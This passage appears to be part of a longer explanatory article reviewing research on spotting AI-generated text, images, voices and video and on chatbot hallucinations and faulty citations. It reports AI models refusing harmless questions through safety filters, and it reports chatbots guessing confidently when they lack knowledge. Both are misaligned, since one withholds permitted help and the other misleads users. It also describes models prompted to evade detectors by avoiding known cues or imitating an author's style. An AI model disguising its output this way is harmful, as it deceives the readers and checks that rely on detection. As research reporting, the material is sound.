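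Specialists' cues are no more reliable. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed research abstracts to readers who knew machine learning. One reader attributed an abstract to AI because it gave no results, and another did so because the English was awkward, but people had written both. A third attributed an AI-written abstract to "a well educated researcher" because it was so clear. Hurried authors leave out results, and people writing in a second language can sound stilted, so these features are weak evidence of who wrote a text.

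Readers also seem to confuse whether a text was written by AI with whether it is false. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people recognised AI-written news as AI 58.6% of the time when it was false, but only 44.6% when it was true.

Wrong guesses can have serious consequences. Akpinar and colleagues recount that the University of Minnesota expelled a PhD student in early 2025 after faculty reviewers judged that parts of his exam resembled ChatGPT's answers in style and structure. He said he had used AI only to check his grammar.

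### Five readers who were nearly always right

The best evidence that people can do this well also comes from Russell and colleagues. They used 300 English nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words, half from American publications such as the *New York Times* and half written by language models. Each AI article had the same title and subtitle as a human one. Readers judged whether each article was AI-generated, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their reasons in a paragraph. They were never told whether they were right.

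The researchers began with five readers and 60 articles. The four who did not use AI for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI-written, which is close to chance, yet their average confidence was 4.0. The fifth, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then hired four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth reader's. On the same 60 articles, these five frequent users of AI caught 93% of the AI texts on average and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones.

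Only these five readers went on to judge the remaining 240 articles. Across all 300, their majority verdict was wrong once, when they took an article by OpenAI's o1-pro model for human writing. The majority correctly identified the paraphrased articles, as well as a batch that o1-pro wrote after the researchers gave it a guide to the readers' own cues and told it to avoid them.

The five readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations. They knew which words models overused at the time, such as "crucial" and "testament", whereas the other readers distrusted any uncommon word. They mentioned sentence structure in 36% (for example, listing exactly three things), grammar in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%, often because everyone quoted in an article spoke alike. One reader watched for names, and 63% of GPT-4o's articles included someone named Emily or Sarah.

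Individually they were less dependable. One caught only 17% of the ordinary o1-pro articles, and none of those written to avoid the cues, because this reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human. The Finnish judges had made the same mistake. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch. Voting corrected these lapses because the readers looked for different things. If five readers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 99% of the time:

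0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² ≈ 0.991

A teacher who reads an essay alone has no such protection.

### Readers who could not tell

Several 2026 studies reached more pessimistic conclusions. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people rated news items on a scale from certainly machine to certainly human, and the average ratings for AI-made and human-written items hardly differed. But about 98% of the items were AI-made, so the comparison rests on very few human texts. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, were also old by then. People who said they knew more about fake news were somewhat more accurate (correlation 0.35).

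*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. Seventeen found no convincing evidence that people could identify AI output better than chance. Several had tested specialists on the kind of text they handle at work.

| Readers | Number | Text | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral and maxillofacial surgeons | 20 | Research manuscripts in their field | 54% |
| Medical school admissions readers | 17 | Personal statements | 56% |
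| University lecturers | 63 | Academic writing like that in student theses | 57% of AI texts, 64% of human texts |
| Trainee teachers | 60 | School essays | 50% |
| Raters for a physical therapy programme | 2 | Personal statements | 97% and 99% |

The last row is an exception, but the review's statistics hardly reflect it. Ramos calculated the margin of error from the number of readers, not the number of texts they judged, so two nearly perfect readers do not count as clearly better than chance.

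In *LLM or Human?*, machine-learning readers judged whether abstracts were written by a human, written by AI, or written by a human and edited by AI. The 33 readers who made these judgments were right on 35 of 98 abstracts, or 36%, while random guessing would give 33%. They identified only 3 of the 33 fully AI-written abstracts. Yet everyone in the study had used language models, and 71% claimed good or in-depth knowledge of them.

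### Whether AI experience explains the difference

Domain expertise alone does not seem to be enough to tell whether AI wrote a text. A surgeon can judge whether a manuscript is sound, but people and language models can both write sound manuscripts. The physical therapy raters may have recognised the AI statements because they knew exactly how applicants write, or because those statements were unusually easy to recognise.

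The evidence that experience with AI helps is good, but the studies differ in other ways, so the gap in scores may not be due to experience alone. The five frequent users read whole articles, while the machine-learning readers saw abstracts, whose strict format leaves little room for personal style. The texts also came from different models. One study used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, and the other used the small Llama 3.1 8B, whose style few people can have known well. Russell and colleagues recruited the last four frequent users because they were similar to the first, who was their best reader, so those four are better evidence than the first, but five people are still very few.

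As in the Finnish test, the kind of experience probably matters more than the amount. People who edit AI prose for a living have to notice overused words to remove them, which isn't necessary when asking a chatbot for recipes or computer code. None of these studies compared both kinds of user and subject specialists on the same texts, so this explanation is untested.

Detection is also easier when people don't try to hide their use of AI. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports that two raters identified AI-written survey answers fairly well, and attributes this mostly to respondents making no effort to disguise them.

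### How software detectors work

One way to detect AI text is to measure how predictable it is. Suppose a language model gives the N words of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N, each in the light of the words before it. The text's perplexity is

(1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had 20 equally likely words to choose from. Language models favour likely words, so their text tends to have low perplexity. Human writing also tends to vary more in how predictable it is, which detector makers call burstiness. GPTZero, the detector that did well on the Turing-test transcripts, uses both measures. Its competitors Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers, which are trained on many texts labelled as human or AI until they can separate the two. Pangram's developers also find human texts that the program wrongly flags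 and train it further on them, a method called "hard-negative mining".

The research group Epoch AI tested all three in 2026. Its human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all published before ChatGPT existed. Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then wrote passages, either from a plain request such as "Write a short story about a lost dog" or by imitating the style of five passages by one of the 99 writers.

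| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| AI texts missed, plain request | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) |
| AI texts missed, style imitation | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Scientific imitations missed | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |
| Fiction imitations missed | 1 of 99 | 2 of 99 | 5 of 99 |

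In Epoch AI's tests, the detectors were nearly perfect when no one tried to disguise the AI text, but they missed many texts when a model was given five samples of an author's work to imitate. Imitations of scientific writing were the hardest to detect, perhaps because the conventions of the genre make people and models sound alike. Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's scientific imitations. Its overall miss rate was 10%, or 6% if "mixed" verdicts count as detections. Epoch AI did not test paraphrasing tools or editing by hand.

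General-purpose models can now do the same job. In May 2026 people mocked the literary magazine *Granta* for asking Claude whether AI had written a prize-winning story. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, argue that *Granta* asked only a few months too early. They gave models a single text, a simple prompt and no web access. Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-written texts, the same as Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. On a smaller sample, accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

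These models were less accurate when a person supplied the ideas and AI wrote or polished the prose. The best of them was right about 80% of the time on such texts. Unlike the trained detectors, these models also give reasons, but the reasons can be poor. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date in a text as evidence that the text was older than language models. When it gave this reason for AI prose built on a person's ideas, it was right only 35% of the time.

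None of this helps the sister much, because Dana's reply is under 40 words long and gives detectors far less evidence than a 500-word passage would.

### How many flagged writers are innocent

The base rate matters for AI detectors just as it did for the pharmacist. Suppose an editor receives 1,000 texts, of which 100 are AI imitations of a human style. At the rates Epoch AI measured, Originality.ai would catch 82% of the imitations, or 82 texts. It would also flag 3.8% of the 900 human texts, or about 35. The share of flagged texts with an innocent author is therefore

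35 / (82 + 35) ≈ 0.30

A detector that wrongly flags only 4% of human writing can therefore be wrong about three in ten of the people it flags. For a fiction magazine, that share would be higher, because 16 of the 19 false positives were fiction. At its rates for fiction, Originality.ai would catch 95 of the 100 imitations but also flag 87 human stories, so nearly half of the flagged writers would be innocent.

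Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, but a detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of human text would still have about a 5% chance of the same result (0.994⁴⁹⁵ ≈ 0.05). The test therefore cannot rule out error rates up to about 0.6%, which would mean wrongly flagging 120 of 20,000 essays that students wrote themselves. The limit could be higher, because this calculation treats the passages as independent and each author supplied five.

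The sample consisted of well-known writers, so it is a weak guide to first-year students, people writing in a second language, or anyone whose style has changed since chatbots became common. Desai and colleagues reduce the uncertainty somewhat, since Pangram 4.1 flagged none of their 9,687 human texts, but one of the researchers works for Pangram's maker and the texts were all in English. A flag is a good reason to ask a student for drafts and notes, but it is not enough to justify expulsion.

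### Pictures

How well people identify AI-generated pictures depends heavily on which pictures the researchers choose. Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes* describes an online test in which more than 50,000 people correctly identified 76% of AI images and 74% of photographs. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) found 62% accuracy among over 12,500 players of a Microsoft quiz. The researchers thought accuracy would probably be lower for images from newer generators, according to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025). In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) deliberately chose difficult cases, and 165 people got 54% right.

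Faces made by newer AI generators can be easier to detect than those made by older ones. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, showed 524 people real and AI-made faces. Before any training, participants were right about 57% of the time when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020, compared with about 78% for GPT-5 and 89% for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The two newer systems tend to give faces a polished, idealised look that people notice without training, while StyleGAN2's faults are small and local.

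Training helped when it covered the flaws of the specific generator that made the pictures. A video and practice questions about GPT-5's flaws raised accuracy on single pictures from 82% to 94%, while general training left it at about 75%. General training also made people reject more genuine photographs in some conditions. Among the 342 participants who returned five months later, accuracy had not fallen significantly. Outside an experiment, however, viewers seldom know which generator might have made a picture.

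### Voices and video

Someone who hears a cloned voice usually wants to know whether it belongs to a particular person. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised an AI voice as AI only about 60% of the time. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) also found that in some conditions listeners could not accurately tell clones from real voices. Brief practice may not help. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, listeners' brains responded differently to real and AI speech after training, but their answers did not improve.

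Odd movement used to make AI-generated video easier to recognize. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed silent clips to 87 people, who identified 79% of those made by animating a still picture but only 43% of those Google's Veo 3 had generated from a written description. Participants also mistook about a third of the real footage for AI-generated video.

By 2026, animated stills had become the harder kind of fake to detect. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested roughly 118 people, mostly students at technical universities, on muted five-second clips of someone speaking. Participants caught 52.6% of the fakes and wrongly called 24% of the real clips fake. They caught only 25% of the animated stills made with one generator, LTX 2.3, so they evidently could not tell these from real clips.

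Detection software did no better on these clips. Each detector's score is how often it would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so 50% is chance. One of the nine detectors scored 94% on an older set of face swaps but 50% on the new videos, where the best score was 70%. Much of the poor performance came from outdated training data. After the researchers retrained the strongest detector on clips from one recent generator, it scored at least 93% on three of the four commercial generators.

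Viewers' doubts give them little warning of a deepfake. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people correctly judged 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes, and they were equally confident about both kinds of video.

### Checks that do not depend on looking or listening

A mother who hears what sounds like her son begging for money on the phone can hang up and ring the number she already has for him instead of analysing the voice. A fraudster can clone a voice from a recording and fake the number on her screen, but neither lets him answer her son's phone, so the check works however good the clone is. It can fail if her son doesn't pick up or the fraudster has taken over his number, and then she can try someone who is likely to be with him.

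Loth and colleagues recommend provenance records over relying on readers' judgement, and name C2PA, a technical standard for recording where a file came from. A camera or editing program that follows the standard attaches a history to the file and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with suitable software can check the signature, which shows who signed the file and no longer matches if somebody alters it. A valid signature does not show that the scene was real, because a person can point a signing camera at a screen. A missing record means little, since many cameras never make one and screenshots don't preserve it.

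A watermark is a signal that a generator puts into its output. Veo 3, whose clips fooled most viewers in *Synthetic Realities*, embeds one called SynthID, which people cannot see but matching software can find. To watermark text, a generator uses certain words slightly more often, according to a secret key. A program with the key can then test whether those words appear more often than expected by chance, though rewriting the text weakens the signal.

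Watermarking also requires the developer's cooperation, and a forger can pick a generator that leaves no mark. So although a watermark is strong evidence that AI made something, its absence is only weak evidence that a person did. If half the pictures in a feed are AI-made and 40% of those carry a detectable watermark, a picture without one still has a 38% chance of being AI-made.

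## Invented and distorted facts

Even if the man knew that a machine wrote Dana's reply, he would not know whether ibuprofen is safe for him. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in detail why models produce them. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn.

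### Rare facts

Many documents give Einstein's birthday, so in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, it learns to assign nearly all the probability to the right date. The model can't infer an obscure person's birthday from their name, so the 364 wrong dates are as plausible to it as the right one, but it still has to continue the sentence with something that looks like a date.

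Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens using an idea from Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the notebook. The chance that the next bird is of a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has just finished the first stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if every sentence in the data is true, and errors in the data can raise the rate.

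According to the theory, the 2021 trial's findings in Dana's reply are more likely to be invented than the general advice. A model can learn about ibuprofen and blood-pressure drugs from many leaflets and web pages, but a single trial may appear in only a handful of documents.

### Producing a true statement and recognising one

Kalai and colleagues also prove a link between producing statements and judging them. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz: it labels a statement true if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. The result is

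error rate when producing text ≥ 2 × (error rate on the quiz) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their real share of the language. The first stage of training tends to make δ small.

For one person whose birthday it has never seen, the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date false. It is therefore wrong about only the true half of the quiz, an error rate of 1/2. With V = 1, E = 364 and δ = 0, the formula says that when the model states a birthday, its error rate is at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. This is close to the error rate of a random guess, which is wrong on 364 dates out of 365.

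Besides missing facts, the way a model processes text can cause errors. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The model processes text in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its working, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

### Grading that rewards guessing

The second stage of training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models works against this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, which is never less than "I don't know" earns. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

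They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore has a positive expected score only when confidence exceeds the threshold. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper's figure of 2 is a misprint). A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, so it should decline. One that is 90% sure would average 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6.

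Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose one chatbot answers all 100 questions and gets 70 right, while another declines 40 and gets 54 of the remaining 60 right. Under the usual rule, the first wins by 70 points to 54. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the first scores 70 − 90 = −20 and the second scores 54 − 18 = 36.

### What the theory leaves out

*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the mathematics, by Kalai and Vempala, defines a fact as any statement in the body of documents the training data comes from. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true, and repeating a Wikipedia error does not count as a hallucination. The 2025 paper separates true statements from false ones, but its main results assume that the training data contains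 no errors, and it discusses myths copied from the internet only briefly.

The lower bound on errors also applies to models after the first stage of training, not to finished products. Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never hallucinate if it used a list of answers and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know". Whether a finished chatbot guesses depends on its later training and on tools such as web search, which can supply a missing fact. The claim about grading is plausible, but it rests on an argument about incentives, not on a comparison of otherwise identical models trained under the two scoring rules.

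Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that teaching a model to answer "I don't know" risks making it withhold correct answers.

The theory's main limitation for readers of long answers is that it sorts responses into right, wrong and "I don't know". It counts a biography with one wrong date as an error, just like one that is false throughout. It also has no clear place for a reply that is true in every sentence but leaves out the important warning.

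### Six kinds of error and what exposes them

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) gives many examples of errors in long answers. The researchers built a system that answers questions about scientific papers and had scientists judge its answers about their own papers. The table lists six kinds of error, roughly from easiest to hardest to notice. All the examples except the voting deadline and the ibuprofen advice come from this study.

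| Error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented entity | A reference to page 13 of a ten-page article | Looking for the thing |
| Altered detail | A difference of at most 14% becomes 16% | Comparing the answer with the original |
| Outdated answer | The voter registration deadline for the last election | A current official source |
| Omission | A list of a method's limitations without the main one | Knowing the whole subject or document |
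| Oversimplification | "A week of ibuprofen is fine with lisinopril", with no word about kidney disease | Knowing the exceptions |
| Faulty reasoning | An answer that treats a crash as normal operation of a safety system | Following each step, usually with domain expertise |

The order is approximate. A reader may spot faulty reasoning without knowing the subject if the last line of the working contradicts the final answer. An altered detail can be very hard to find if the original is a paper record in another city.

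*New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) describes an error that is easy to detect. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results, presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. A user might assume that Google had found a serious report. Common sense is enough to raise suspicion, and opening the source page and checking its date would probably settle the matter.

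One subtle error arose when a scientist asked Martin-Boyle and colleagues' system, "What is a diffractive optic?" The answer described a device that changes the direction, phase, amplitude or polarisation of light through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. It reads like a textbook and is on topic, but it leaves out diffraction, the spreading and interference of light waves, which is how these devices work. The list has "diffusion" where a hurried reader would expect "diffraction". The scientist saw at once that the answer had the basic mechanism wrong. A careful outsider might wonder why the explanation never mentions the process in the device's name, but would need a physics source to know what should be there.

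One answer in the study expanded "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem", an error anyone could catch because the initials don't match. BVI stands for blade-vortex interaction, and the noise occurs when a helicopter rotor's blades meet swirling air left by other blades. The answer then discussed "monopole" terms, when the noise involves "dipole" terms, a mistake only somebody who knows acoustics would notice.

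### What scientists noticed in answers about their own papers

In the first of the study's two phases, two scientists wrote 68 questions about their papers and commented on the answers. The scientists and a specialist in language models, whom the paper calls the developer, then labelled the problems described in the comments. They used 49 labels: 20 that the scientists and the developer both used, 14 that only the developer used and 15 that only the scientists used. After discussion, the team settled on 20 patterns of error in seven categories.

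One answer was about the testing of an array of 185 microphones before its first real use. It named a place and a year and reported that eight microphones had needed replacing. The scientist called the answer accurate but incomplete because it left out the main test, which came first and had produced most of the lessons for improving the array. The scientist labelled this both an incomplete answer and a chronological error, while the developer labelled it "lacks detail" and "crucial information missing" and did not mention the order of events.

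The developer was labelling the scientist's written comments and so already knew that a test was missing, which weakens this evidence. The example suggests that the scientist better understood the kind of mistake, but it cannot show how often a developer would miss such an error when reading only the answer.

In the second phase, ten other scientists each wrote twelve questions about three of their own papers. They first commented freely on the answers and then went through a checklist of 34 questions based on the error patterns. The table shows how many scientists pointed out each kind of error at each stage.

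| Error | Free comments | Checklist stage |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Got details wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented details in references | 1 | 8 |
| Left a gap in the order of events | 0 | 1 |

The scientists readily noticed when an answer misrepresented their work, but few looked at its references until prompted by the checklist. Their domain expertise seems to have directed their attention to the science. They could have checked a journal name, but most did not think to.

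These ten experts had written the papers in question, so they were unusually well placed to judge the answers. Readers who know the field but not the particular paper would probably miss more errors. The results show which errors such experts mention first, but not what share they catch, because nobody established how many errors the answers contained. Everyone used the checklist second, so some of its benefit may come from rereading the answers. The system ran on Mixtral 8x7B, a small model that was old by 2026, and the newest models probably make a different mix of errors.

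### How students say they notice errors

Students have less domain expertise to rely on. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer engineering students at Khalifa University how they identify hallucinations. In 54% of the 96 useful comments, students relied on their own impression of the answer, most often that it seemed illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. The other 46% described a check. In about 70% of those checks, or about a third of all the comments, students compared the answer with something outside the chatbot, such as lecture slides, a book or the result of running the code. In the rest, they went back to the same model.

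Some students described hallucinations as convincing, so a general impression is a doubtful way to find them. A false answer that fits what a student already believes will not seem unexpected. Shoufan and Esmaeil also suspect a bias in the kinds of error that students report. Students reported invented references and false facts most often, but these are also the easiest errors to verify, and students who accepted a flawed explanation would not have known to report it.

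The study shows which methods students use, or say they use, but not which methods work, because it never tested whether students could find an error. The percentages are shares of comments, so a student who mentioned three methods is counted three times. Computer engineers can run a program to see whether it works, but history students have no equivalent test, so they may rely on different methods.

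### Error rates in late 2026

Published error rates vary widely because the tests measure different things. The lowest rates come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Google gave 18 models 544 tasks that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. They chose tasks that at least one earlier model had failed. Each model attempted every task six times without web search or other tools.

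Several tests before the American midterm elections were closer to ordinary use. About four in ten American adults use chatbots to search for information, according to the Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections*. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR story from early November, reports on a test of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The figures below for that test come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). The other tests are reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) and Wilkins's *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (2026).

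| Task | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary tasks, best five models | A failed attempt | 2% to 4% |
| Elementary tasks, weakest model | A failed attempt | 31% |
| Voting logistics, October | An outdated or inaccurate answer | 13.9% |
| Voting logistics, October | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| False narratives, August | Not correctly debunking the narrative | About 25% |
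| Election questions, May | At least one factual error in the answer | Nearly 36% |
| 3,000 AI-written voter guides | Basic information wrong | Up to 48% |

A long answer gives a model more chances to make at least one mistake, so the 36% does not mean that a third of individual statements were false. The 48% is the highest rate in that review, not an average.

Error rates in the voting test varied widely by product. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. One of Claude's answers gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, which could prevent someone from voting. Anthropic told NPR that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had found similar results on the web interface.

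A chatbot can make fewer errors by answering fewer questions, so an error rate is easier to interpret alongside the share of questions the model declined. Kelly and colleagues, who counted refusals separately, found that about 10% of attempts across all 18 models failed, but only 3% of those failures, or roughly 0.3% of all attempts, were refusals. Only Anthropic's models refused, at rates of up to 1.9%, and these refusals came from safety filters blocking harmless questions, not from models admitting ignorance. Only 4% of the wrong answers were noncommittal. When these models did not know, they nearly always answered anyway, as expected from Kalai and colleagues' theory.

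None of this measures how well the newest models recall obscure facts, because 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test came from misreading pictures. Hu and colleagues cite an accuracy of around 50% for leading models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. That figure comes from earlier papers, so it may understate what models could do by late 2026.

Some answers are marked wrong because of mistakes in the test. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder benchmark, and found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered one of those questions correctly would lose the point. The problem was much smaller in Kelly and colleagues' study, where an audit found that only about 3% of the answers marked wrong might have been defensible.

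### Why rarer errors can be harder to catch

CyberScoop reported in 2026 that chatbots have become better at basic facts but are still not reliable enough to be a main source of accurate or complete information. If obvious errors disappear faster than subtle ones, a growing share of the remaining errors will be hard to notice.

Suppose an older chatbot makes 20 errors in 100 answers, 15 obvious and 5 subtle, and a reader catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. On average, the reader finds 13.5 + 0.5 = 14 of the 20, or 70%. A newer chatbot makes 4 errors in 100 answers, 1 obvious and 3 subtle. The same reader finds 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 of the 4, or 30%. The newer chatbot is still much safer, because the number of errors the reader misses falls from 6 to 2.8, but its errors are more than twice as likely to go unnoticed.

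These numbers are invented, but many of the errors that Kelly and colleagues found were similarly small. In about 40% of failed tasks, the model's answer was off by one or had a single wrong element (32% according to a second AI judge). Someone would have to count the mugs to notice the difference between six and seven, so a user who relied on the chatbot's count would miss the error.

Trying a similar question first gives little protection. Kelly and colleagues grouped their tasks in sets of four that required the same skill. When one of the twelve best models failed any task in a set, it usually failed only one and solved the other three on every attempt. A user who tested the model on one of those three would conclude that it could do the fourth.

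Finding an error also takes more work as errors become rarer. At the 13.9% rate in the voting test, a person who checks every answer finds a mistake about once in seven answers, and at 1% about once in a hundred. After ninety correct answers, a person is tempted to stop checking, although the next answer may be no less likely to be wrong than the first.

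## Citations that do not exist or do not support the claim

Few people look up the references in an AI answer. A reference seems to spare readers from judging the answer themselves, because anyone can check the source. Dana's reply, for example, cited a 2021 trial, with authors, journal and page numbers. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people trust AI answers more when they include citations, and that Google's users rarely compare its AI summaries with the sources.

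### How a citation gets into an answer

A model without a search tool writes references from memory. It is more likely to invent the details for an obscure trial than for a famous textbook, and it may combine an author, title and journal that do not belong together. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they wrote, depending on the model and the date.

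Recognizing a researcher's name in a reference is little evidence that the reference exists. Zhao and colleagues found that real researchers named in invented references had 68.8% more publications than researchers named in comparable genuine references.

A product with a search tool instead finds pages and gives the model passages from them. The model then writes an answer and marks which passage each sentence comes from, and the product turns the marks into links. The pages nearly always exist, but the search may return a poor or outdated one. The model may also add something from its training that none of the pages contain, or put a mark on the wrong sentence. Some systems may write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards.

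Letting an AI tool search for documents therefore reduces invented sources more than it reduces unsupported claims. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

### Four levels of citation error

Citation errors fall into four levels, each of which takes more work to detect than the one before. The times below are rough estimates per citation.

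| Level | Error | Check | Time | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The source does not exist | Search for the title, or look at the journal's contents page | 1 to 5 minutes | Anyone with web access |
| 2 | The source exists, but the quotation or details are false | Open it, compare the details and search for the quoted words | 5 to 15 minutes | Anyone who can get the full text |
| 3 | The source is real but does not support the claim | Read the relevant parts closely | 15 minutes to several hours | A careful reader for simple claims, otherwise a domain expert |
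| 4 | The source supports the claim but is unreliable or superseded | Look for retractions, newer editions and later studies, and judge the methods | Minutes for a retraction, hours or days for the methods | A librarian for retractions and editions, a domain expert for the methods |

Dana's reference could fail at any of these levels. If the trial does not exist, a search for its title finds nothing, and the journal has a different article on those pages. If the trial exists but came out in 2012, or if the article does not contain the words "no effect on the kidneys", the man can find that out by opening it.

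Suppose instead that the date and the quotation are right, but the trial tested ibuprofen in healthy 25-year-olds who took no blood-pressure drug. The trial then provides no evidence about combining ibuprofen with lisinopril. The man might notice this if the summary describes the participants. If the researchers had tested the kidneys too soon to see any harm, he would probably need a pharmacist to spot the problem.

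Finally, the trial may have studied people on lisinopril and found no effect, but with only 20 patients, and a much larger trial may since have found harm. The advice would then be bad even though the citation was accurate. Guidelines also go out of date. The American Heart Association issued a new guideline on high blood pressure in 2025, so a chatbot could quote the previous edition accurately and give superseded advice.

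A failed search does not prove that a source is invented. When Zhao and colleagues first looked up millions of references in two large databases, 4.9% had no match, often because the source was not academic or the software had misread the title. Cleaning the data and searching again reduced this to 1.54%, before they tried Google Scholar.

A bad citation can also accompany a true statement. In *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about a urological disease, the reviewers needed a separate category for links that led to the wrong source even though that source contained the information.

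*When fluency outpaces provenance* similarly distinguishes whether a source of health information exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for what the user plans to do. A list of links often shows only that the sources exist. Patients may lack the database access, time, language skills or medical knowledge to check the rest.

### Citation precision and recall

Researchers use two measures to score the citations in an answer:

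citation recall = factual statements that their citations fully support / all factual statements

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

Suppose an answer makes ten factual statements. Eight have one citation each and two have none. Six of the eight citations support their statements, so recall is 6/10, or 60%, and precision is 6/8, or 75%. If the chatbot dropped the two bad citations, precision would rise to 100% but recall would stay at 60%, because four statements would still have no supporting citation.

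Scores also depend on how the judge treats partial support. *MedCite* (2025), a study of medical answers, used a language model as the judge. For recall, the model judged whether a document fully supported the statement, while for precision it could also answer that the document supported part of it.

### Medical answers

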